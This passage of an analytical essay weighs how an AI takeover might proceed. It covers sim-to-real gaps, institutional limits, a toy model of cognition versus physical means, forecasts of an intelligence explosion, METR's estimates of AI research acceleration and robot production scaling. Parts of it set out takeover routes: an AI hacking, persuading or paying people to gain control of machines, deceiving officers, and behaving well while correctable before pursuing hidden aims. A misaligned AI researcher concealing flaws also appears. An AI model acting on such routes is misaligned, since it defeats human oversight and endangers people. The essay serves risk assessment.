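People also know much that they have never put into words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, discusses the argument that employees are useful mainly because they pick up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. An AI tool that does a job at five out of ten on its first day may still be at five a year later unless its developer replaces the model. Chip factories depend heavily on skills that workers learn through practice.

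Developers often make up for a lack of experience by letting AI practise in a simulation. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the robotics company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk. The company collected years' worth of practice in a few hours and moved the trained model to a real robot, which walked without further changes. The method works less well for many other tasks because the simulation differs from reality in ways that matter. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

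Lee thinks similar gaps exist far outside robotics. They would explain why AI has made great progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity but has had a modest effect on lawyers, architects and salespeople. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, whereas a salesperson learns whether a pitch works by trying it on customers. Lee doesn't expect massive disruption to reach other professions in 2027 or 2028.

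The skills an AI would need to gain power seem particularly hard to practise in a data centre. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm*, Patel mentions building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each requires dealing with the outside world, and the results may take months or years to arrive. Reading about such skills, for example in biographies of Lyndon Johnson, doesn't give an AI experience of using them.

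Patel has since become much less confident that this will hold AI back for long. In November 2026, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he expects automated AI research to produce a great deal of progress in one year. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still argued that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects AI research to remove that weakness within a few years.

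Specialists disagree about whether it will. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any AI or simulator that an AI has to keep correcting its picture of the world (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named a sim-to-real gap that remains hard to cross, according to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Kyle Vedder is more optimistic about robots. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects them to follow the path of language models, first learning from a huge stock of recorded examples and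 then practising in simulation.

Christiano accepts that there is a gap but thinks a superintelligence could cross it. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that such an AI will be good at learning from real-world experience, so even one trained entirely inside a data centre could adapt quickly once it began to act outside.

People already do something similar. A pilot who has trained in a simulator still has things to learn in a real aircraft, but needs fewer flights than a beginner. AI copies might also be able to pool their lessons, and ten thousand copies working for one day would collect 27 years of experience between them. This would help most with skills where feedback comes quickly, such as persuading a customer or finding a flaw in a program. It wouldn't shorten an election campaign or show this week how voters will feel next year. Christiano's reply is therefore stronger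 for hacking and everyday persuasion than for holding a coalition together over several years.

### Institutions that set the pace

Even a skilled AI with a finished design often needs somebody's permission to use it. Cowen imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for medicines. Patients won't get ten times as many new medicines if the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs no faster than before. He also lists obstacles unrelated to regulation, such as a shortage of energy or employees who hate AI.

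Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this economic model, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole group. His example is a basketball team whose one bad defender lets opponents keep taking open shots. As AI improves, people will become the worst performers in teams that mix people and AIs, and a still cleverer AI will add little. The model fits a hospital better than it fits a group of AIs that write software together. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which AI doesn't have to collaborate with people.

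He says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point to annual economic growth. An economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after thirty years.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument when he debated Kokotajlo in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025). He expects changes in business models, laws and habits to take longer than any other step between an invention and its effects on society. The internet let people look up a fact in seconds instead of going to a library, but most jobs involved many other tasks, so office work didn't become ten times faster.

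Narayanan also thinks most tasks are more like writing than like chess. People play chess worse than computers because they can't calculate enough. Writers are limited by other things, such as not knowing enough about the world, and there may be a limit to how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo replied that an AI wouldn't have to be far better than people at each task. Like Cold Takes, he based his argument on how many AIs there could be. He said a million aliens only slightly better than the best humans at everything would rival humanity within a few years if their population doubled every six months.

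Kokotajlo agreed that bottlenecks would slow a superintelligence down, but expected it to automate the economy in about one year, rather than the twenty that others might predict. He based this on wartime factory conversions and on how fast the best organisations already work, estimating that SpaceX makes progress about five times faster than Boeing. His comparison suggests that bad management and cautious rules cause much of the delay in ordinary industry. But SpaceX still takes years to develop a rocket, and its lead over Boeing doesn't show how much faster SpaceX itself could go.

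#### Capability and power

For takeover, the most important part of the debate was Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. One of the hosts summarised capability as belonging to the AI itself and power as the permissions people grant it. People could build a brilliant AI and still refuse to let it own wealth, run factories or work unsupervised. Narayanan relies on banks, hospitals, schools and government agencies to enforce such limits, because they decide how to use AI in their own work, whatever the AI companies want. He said that if people put AI in charge of factories and let it own wealth, they would already have "massively lost", even without a catastrophe.

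Kokotajlo agreed that an AI could in principle be capable without having power, but he expected the US government, out of fear of China, to give AI power soon after it became capable. Narayanan thought the public would resist, because more Americans are apprehensive about AI than excited. Public worry is evidence for his view, but governments that feared a rival have often built weapons that worried their own citizens.

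Defining power as permission also leaves out any power an AI takes without permission. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI may have more technical access than its owners authorised and may influence the people who hold the right to decide. They count resources, delegated authority and coordination among the things that turn cognition into effective power.

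### A toy model of thinking and physical means

A formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *C* stand for an agent's cognition, *R* for the physical means it commands, and *P* for its physical power, meaning how much it can change in the world. Economists use the same kind of formula to describe how well machines can replace workers. What follows is a toy model with invented numbers, and it doesn't estimate any real quantity:

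*P* = (0.5·*C*^*r* + 0.5·*R*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The number *r* measures how easily thinking can replace physical means. If *r* is 1, they replace each other perfectly. If *r* is a large negative number, they work like flour and eggs in a recipe, where a cook with plenty of one is still limited by the other.

When *C* and *R* are both 1, *P* is also 1. If *C* then rises to 1,000 while *R* stays at 1, the effect on *P* depends on *r*. When *r* is −1, *P* rises only to about 2, and no further increase in *C* can push it past 2. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of *C* × *R*, which is about 32. When *r* is 0.5, *P* rises to about 266.

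The dispute about physical limits is largely about *r*. Kelly and Cowen describe a world where *r* is well below zero, while someone who thinks a superintelligence could do almost anything with a few helpers must believe *r* is higher. Nobody has measured *r* for the tasks involved in a takeover, and it surely varies between them. An AI needs very little equipment to break into a badly protected computer, but it can't build a chip factory by thinking alone.

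The strongest reply to the critics is that *R* wouldn't stay at 1. *R* includes any people and machines that the AI hires, persuades or hacks, so the AI can use its cognition to raise it. The table adds a case in which the AI raises *R* to 10.

| Value of *r* | *P* when *C* = 1,000 and *R* = 1 | *P* when *C* = 1,000 and *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 20 |
| close to 0 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 266 | 302 |

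Multiplying an AI's physical means by ten adds only about 14% to its power if *r* is 0.5, but multiplies its power by ten if *r* is −1. So anyone who thinks that thought alone achieves little should expect a clever AI to put most of its effort into gaining control of people and machines. Critics can answer that other people guard those machines and that raising *R* takes time. The dispute is then less about laboratories and factories and more about how well an AI could persuade, pay and hack.

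Takeover also requires only an advantage over opponents, so an AI with limited output might still win. Suppose the world's physical means add up to 1, the AI takes its share from people, and people's cognition is 1 while the AI's is 1,000. To match people's power, the AI needs about 38% of the physical means if *r* is −1, about 0.1% as *r* approaches 0, and none if *r* is 0.5. Even 0.1% is a lot to acquire in secret, since 0.1% of the world's workers is around 3.5 million people, more than any company employs.

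These shares change if people have AI on their side. Narayanan wants developers to design AI systems so that the best defence against one that malfunctions is another AI. If loyal AI systems raised people's cognition from 1 to 500, the share that the hostile AI needed as *r* approached 0 would rise from 0.1% to a third. However, the toy model treats all physical means as interchangeable, even though one armoured division could overpower a thousand bakeries. An AI that controlled the right 0.1% could be far more dangerous than the formula suggests.

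### Delaying an invention and preventing a takeover

Slow experiments delay new medicines, reactors and weapons, but they would prevent a takeover only if every workable plan needed new technology. Yudkowsky once sketched a plan that needs it, in which an AI orders custom proteins by email and an unwitting helper mixes them to make the first of a series of microscopic machines. If any stage failed, the AI would have to run trials. It would need premises, staff and a cover story, and each trial would give people another chance to notice. An AI that relied on existing weapons and soldiers would avoid most of the experiments, but its larger plan would be harder to keep secret.

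An AI's lack of practised skill would matter less once it was in control, because it could rule the people who run its chip factories, as a king rules his miners and smiths. To take control, though, it would need political and military skill. If it had to gain that skill from real experience, it would make its beginner's mistakes in front of people who could still switch it off. This protection is weaker if companies have given the AI years of ordinary work in offices and government departments, where it could learn how those institutions operate without doing anything suspicious.

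The slow institutions Cowen describes are good evidence about economic growth but poor evidence about takeover, because someone seizing power doesn't have to wait for approval as a drug company does. The Bolsheviks took the Russian capital in about two days in 1917, when electricity had not yet reached most Russian villages. Slow institutions can even help an attacker, because a government that takes months to agree on a new rule may also take too long to agree to disconnect a data centre.

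Limits on authority are more useful against a seizure of control, because people designed many of them to stop ambitious insiders. In the United States, for example, two officers have to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so an AI that deceived only one of them could not launch it. Nobody knows how well such rules would hold against an AI far more persuasive than any human conspirator. They also protect people only while they stay in force. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the restrictions on an AI when it is first deployed are incomplete evidence of the restrictions it will have later, because operators may expand its role. An army that required two human signatures for every drone strike might drop the rule during a war if the enemy's drones were firing first.

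## How fast AI could go from human level to far beyond it

How quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it affects how long such rules would have to hold and how much people could strengthen them first. Most people who expect this to happen quickly do so because AI would by then be doing the research that improves AI.

### How the feedback loop works

AI companies improve their models by buying more chips and by finding better methods. To find a better method, a researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way to filter the training text, writes the code, and trains a small model to test it. If the change helps, the company tries it on a bigger model. A method that gets the same result with half the computing helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic has called such discoveries "compute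 multipliers".

If AI could do all the work of AI research, a company could fill its data centres with AI systems doing that research. Their discoveries would make the next models smarter and reduce the computing power needed to run them. The same chips would then support more and better AI researchers, who would make the next discoveries sooner.

The loop speeds up only if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes *m* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *m*/2 times as long as the one before. If *m* is 1.6 and the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.2 months and the third about 2.6, and all the doublings together take less than 20 months, however many there are. In reality, some limit on efficiency would end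 the series. If *m* is 2.5, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about two and a half years.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and twice as many researchers sharing the same chips won't get twice as much done. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally, so doubling the labour alone multiplies research output by the square root of two, or about 1.4. The loop then speeds up only if *m* is below 1.4. With *m* at 1.6, the series of doublings that would have fitted into 20 months slows down instead, with each doubling taking about 13% longer than the last. But better methods can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and each generation of AI researchers would be cleverer as well as more numerous. The numbers here are invented and no one knows the real ones, yet small differences in them determine whether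 progress explodes or slows down.

Erdil doubts the explosion for roughly this reason. He told Patel that a loop running on a fixed pool of chips would have to continue through many tenfold improvements to produce about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence that it would is too weak to justify much confidence. Kokotajlo expects many of AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated.

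The history of AI gives some support to Erdil's view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Greenblatt why AI progress has depended so much on bigger computers if clever research is so powerful. Many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the methods worked only after computing power had grown. Greenblatt replied that a weaker version could probably have worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, if people had got all the details right. Plentiful computing power lets researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, so more careful work could have made up for having less of it. This is plausible, but nobody ran those experiments at the time.

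### Whether AI can do the whole job

Some features of AI research make it easier to automate than most professions. Greenblatt pointed out that a company can ask an AI to train a small model on eight chips, score the result, and reward the AI for doing better. Someone trying to halve a model's training time can see when he is halfway there, while progress toward proving a theorem is often hard to judge. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Greenblatt expects "pretty good, but not amazing" transfer of skill from such small tasks to the research that matters.

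Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel replied to in November, objected that someone first has to define a score that captures what people want and leaves an AI no way to cheat. She thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that good scores already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that discoveries made for one purpose often turn out to be useful for others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

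Wu's objection also concerned data, which someone has to find or create. Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from text that models generated. AI researchers do this work without expertise in other subjects, so AIs doing AI research could probably do it too. The study covered only the first stage of training, so it doesn't show how much later stages depend on human experts.

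AI is weaker at judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested models on tasks relevant to automating AI research. METR's earlier tests had found that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long it takes people, was doubling every four months. The new tests included more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

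Good judgment matters more when chips are scarce, because a researcher who can run only a few large experiments has to choose the right ones. Greenblatt thinks AI can already match mediocre researchers in the field, but says mediocre researchers aren't much help. Patel accepts that AI has solved famous mathematical problems without showing that it can ask deep questions, but he thinks AI research needs fewer such questions than mathematics does, since companies care mainly about whether a method works. If he is right, the weakness METR found may slow the loop without stopping it.

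### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion use several milestones that are easy to confuse. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) forecasts two of them. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it close to wildly superhuman AI. Greenblatt's milestones are the full automation of AI research and AI that beats all humans at any job.

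| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Progress in one year after full automation | Four or five years' worth |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI that beats all humans at any job | About 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
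| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same as Erdil's | More than 50% before 2029 |

Greenblatt forecasts four or five years of AI progress in a single year, which would be very hard to achieve. He compares five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which he estimates took a little over a thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Without a matching increase in chips, AI researchers would have to make up the difference through better methods alone. He expects AI to beat people at every job about a year after AI research is automated. His median dates for the two steps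 are two or three years apart because they also reflect futures in which the second step takes much longer.

Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume in their forecasts that developers don't deliberately slow down. Christiano told Patel that he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a government or company took this advice, the forecasts could turn out wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

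The November forecasts also share much of their evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, every forecaster in the new update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and the biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. The update and the METR report are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence for a fast explosion.

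Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave a date by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. A third method gave late 2027, using Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads, which Patel reports had risen from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. These methods draw heavily on data from one company over a short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

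Superintelligence might also arrive more slowly, without a sudden improvement in methods. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), describes a scenario from a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, that starts with a thousand copies of a human-level AI. If the number of copies grew tenfold every year, there would be a hundred million after five years, thinking much faster than people and sharing what they learned. Together they might count as superintelligent even if no single copy were smarter than a person. Unless each copy came to need much less computing power, this growth would require a hundred thousand times as much of it, so its speed would depend partly on the supply of chips and electricity.

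### How much AI has sped up research so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the report that changed so many forecasts. As Bot Mutiny reported in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

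The published part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

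AI's share of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, though they think other factors played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

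Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates that researchers' labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double overall progress. If bigger training runs and better methods used to contribute equally, and only the methods speed up, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Because experiments don't speed up along with labour, she squares that range and gets a labour speed-up of roughly four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten because ideas run out sooner when progress is faster.

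Cotra says ten times the labour is like every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, rather than each having ten assistants. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits her estimate, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Counting output has problems too. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

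Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

AI may have contributed even if progress didn't accelerate, because progress might have slowed without it if ideas are getting harder to find. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give AI much more credit in November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though Google DeepMind wrote that assessment itself. AI may also help Anthropic more than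 it helps Google, or Google's pace may have changed between the two statements.

Suppose going from human-level to wildly superhuman AI would take five years at the 2024 pace of progress. At twice that pace it would take two and a half years, and at the pace Greenblatt expects, about one year. A doubling is therefore still short of the explosion he forecasts. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. People still do part of the research and companies are still adding chips, so no one has yet observed fully automated AI research on fixed hardware.

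For assessing takeover risk, these figures are mainly useful as estimates of how much time people have. An index of well-specified tasks measures little of an AI's ability to recruit accomplices or command an army, and even a perfect forecast of when AI will become superintelligent would not settle whether it could win without robots. If intelligence alone is enough for takeover, faster progress raises the risk by bringing forward the date when an AI could win. If not, faster progress could still shorten the time people have to prepare for AI that does have robots.

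### What people could do with a longer interval

Bensinger and colleagues wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to stop building superintelligence. They argue that AI usually far surpasses people at a task very soon after it can do the task at all. Critics reply that this has often been false. A computer program won a game against a human in a chess tournament in 1967, but thirty years passed before one beat the world champion in a match. However, chess programs did not design their successors, so their slow progress is weak evidence of how fast AI that does so would improve.

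The critics' main complaint is that the essay leaves out a period of several years with AI near human level, which could change the outcome. During that time, AI would help defenders find security holes, governments would see AI systems misbehave and decide what to do about some of them, and safety researchers would have thousands of capable assistants. One critic thinks a three-year period like this would make takeover about a third as likely. That estimate is a personal judgment, but there are good reasons to expect some reduction.

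Defenders of the essay compare AI to a dragon that a city raises from an egg. The citizens can learn a lot from a dragon too small to hurt them, but at some point it becomes strong enough to burn the city. Whether it grew in a day or a decade, they then find out if their methods work on a dragon that size. Critics answer that every test differs somewhat from the real thing, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They say a pessimist therefore has to explain which difference would make the methods fail.

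An AI that wants power and understands its situation has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, and to stop once they can't. Ten years of good behaviour by such an AI would therefore be poor evidence that it would keep behaving well. A long interval between human-level AI and AI far beyond it would still help if some of these AIs hid their aims badly, because people could catch them and learn what to look for. It would help much less if all of them hid their aims well.

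The same problem affects AI helpers. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to give a Superhuman AI Researcher the right aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in "an extremely bad position". Such a researcher could do careless safety work, keep quiet about flaws or pass its own aims on to the next model. Christiano also relies on AI helpers. He thinks no single current approach to controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working, and he hopes AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

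People can use an AI they don't trust if they can check its work. When an AI reports a security hole and proposes a repair, an engineer can test whether the hole exists and the repair closes it. An argument that a future AI will stay obedient is much harder to check. METR's tests suggest that AI also improves more slowly at this kind of judgment-based work than at coding. A few years of human-level AI might therefore make computer networks much safer while leaving people almost as unsure as before about the aims of the AI protecting those networks.

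People also have to notice that the interval has begun. Anthropic has a policy on what to do when AI dramatically accelerates its progress, and it told investors that it might "imminently" reach that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra interprets the review to mean that Anthropic had already reached the point of dramatic acceleration. METR's specialists had unusually good access to the data. A legislature that relied on published test scores would probably notice later and have less of the interval left.

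Even if everybody noticed the interval between human-level AI and far more capable AI, it could be wasted if companies raced one another or if someone stole a system that its developers were holding back. A longer interval would also give companies more time to build robots that a hostile AI could later use. How many they could build depends on how long it takes the number of robots to double.

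## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Robot makers are starting from a very small base. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the full year. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

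Other counts differ widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of the year (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The counters may define humanoids differently, but they agree that nearly all of them come from China. In 2025 the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026).

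Few of these humanoid robots do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) say that most humanoids can't do much useful work yet and that people mainly buy them for research or marketing. They also estimate that the output of other kinds of robot is far larger.

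| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and most of the arms stay in one place on a factory floor. The drones would be more useful to an AI looking for machines to misuse. But an industry that runs without people needs machines that can replace builders, miners and electricians, and no robot in the table can do that yet.

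### Whether smarter AI would make robots useful

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that hardware is not the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines already do skilled work when a person supplies the thinking. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Binder adds that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld.

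Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes this, mainly because robot hands still fall far short of human ones. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while a Unitree robot hand has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the world's most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can carry only 4 kg. Better hands may need new materials, such as artificial skin and muscle. An AI could suggest designs, but someone would still have to make them and test them through a month of hard use. Inference Magazine expects AI to reduce the number of these tests without eliminating them.

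Robots also lack training data, because nobody has recorded human movement on the scale of internet text. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes thin gloves from Meta that record the position of a person's fingers and how hard they press, even when an object hides the fingers from a camera. He suggests that an AI could pay people to wear such gloves. It could then direct their work while collecting data for its robots.

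A reader of the Inference Magazine article replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI that couldn't do much better would hardly be superintelligent. This is a good argument that a superintelligent AI could quickly learn to control robots. But people mostly use remote-controlled machines in places they can't go themselves, where they accept slow and expensive work. These uses show that existing hardware can do some skilled jobs, but not that it could do them cheaply enough to run an economy.

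Today's general-purpose models also react too slowly for many physical tasks. Clark reports on a test of 50 games and web tasks in which delay leads to failure. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of them in real time, whereas models that reasoned at length passed 70 or 80% when the tasks paused while they reasoned. The test didn't involve robots, but robots also have to act in real time. Smaller, faster models can handle a robot's movements while a large one plans. Wildly superhuman AI would probably design better small models, but it could still use only as many robots as factories had built.

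### How fast people could build them

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand for them would be almost unlimited, and money would no longer be a constraint. The study assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories, without superintelligent managers or robots that build robots.

The first estimate comes from earlier surges in demand. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. American and European output of artillery shells was barely growing before Russia invaded Ukraine, and grew by a factor of 1.7 a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar surge in demand for robots, output of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of robot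 arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

Building factories would take much of the first year. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. New factories in most Western countries take two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so finding workers wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

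Parts are harder because precision reducers, unlike cameras, batteries and most other components, aren't yet made in enormous quantities. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation that a joint needs. The simple humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would require more reducers per robot, which could reduce the number of robots built. However, reducers don't have to be made as precisely as computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times.

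By one estimate, if the surge came at the end of 2027, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), which doesn't assume such a surge, forecasts just over 510,000 in 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock at a human pace would do the work of about 44 million full-time employees, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. That would be a lot of labour for a single owner, but far too little to replace people.

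### Robots that build more robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known attempt to estimate how fast robots could multiply by building more robots. They call it a rough research note. It divides the process into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and very small machines.

#### People working under AI direction

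Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before there are many robots, much as Cotra and Kokotajlo imagine, and to coordinate whole factories. Studies of people in the same job suggest that the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so Forethought allows a factor of 2 for better workers. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, which gives a factor of 3 for better management. Another factor of 2 comes from office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

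A tenfold rise seems optimistic. In many poor countries most people already do manual work, so few office workers could switch to it. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, which the three factors don't include. But even a doubling would matter for takeover, because it needs no advance in robotics and would get millions of people used to following an AI's instructions.

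#### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

In a fully automated industry, many different machines would make one another's parts, rather than each robot copying itself. The robot doubling time is how long these machines would take to double their number. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate the doubling time with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour.

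One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare the value of their buildings and equipment with the value they add each year. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6, or about two years. If new machines went to work immediately, compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years. Forethought then lengthens the estimate to account for construction time and the cost of human labour, and shortens it because robots would work at night and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. The resulting doubling time is about one year or less.

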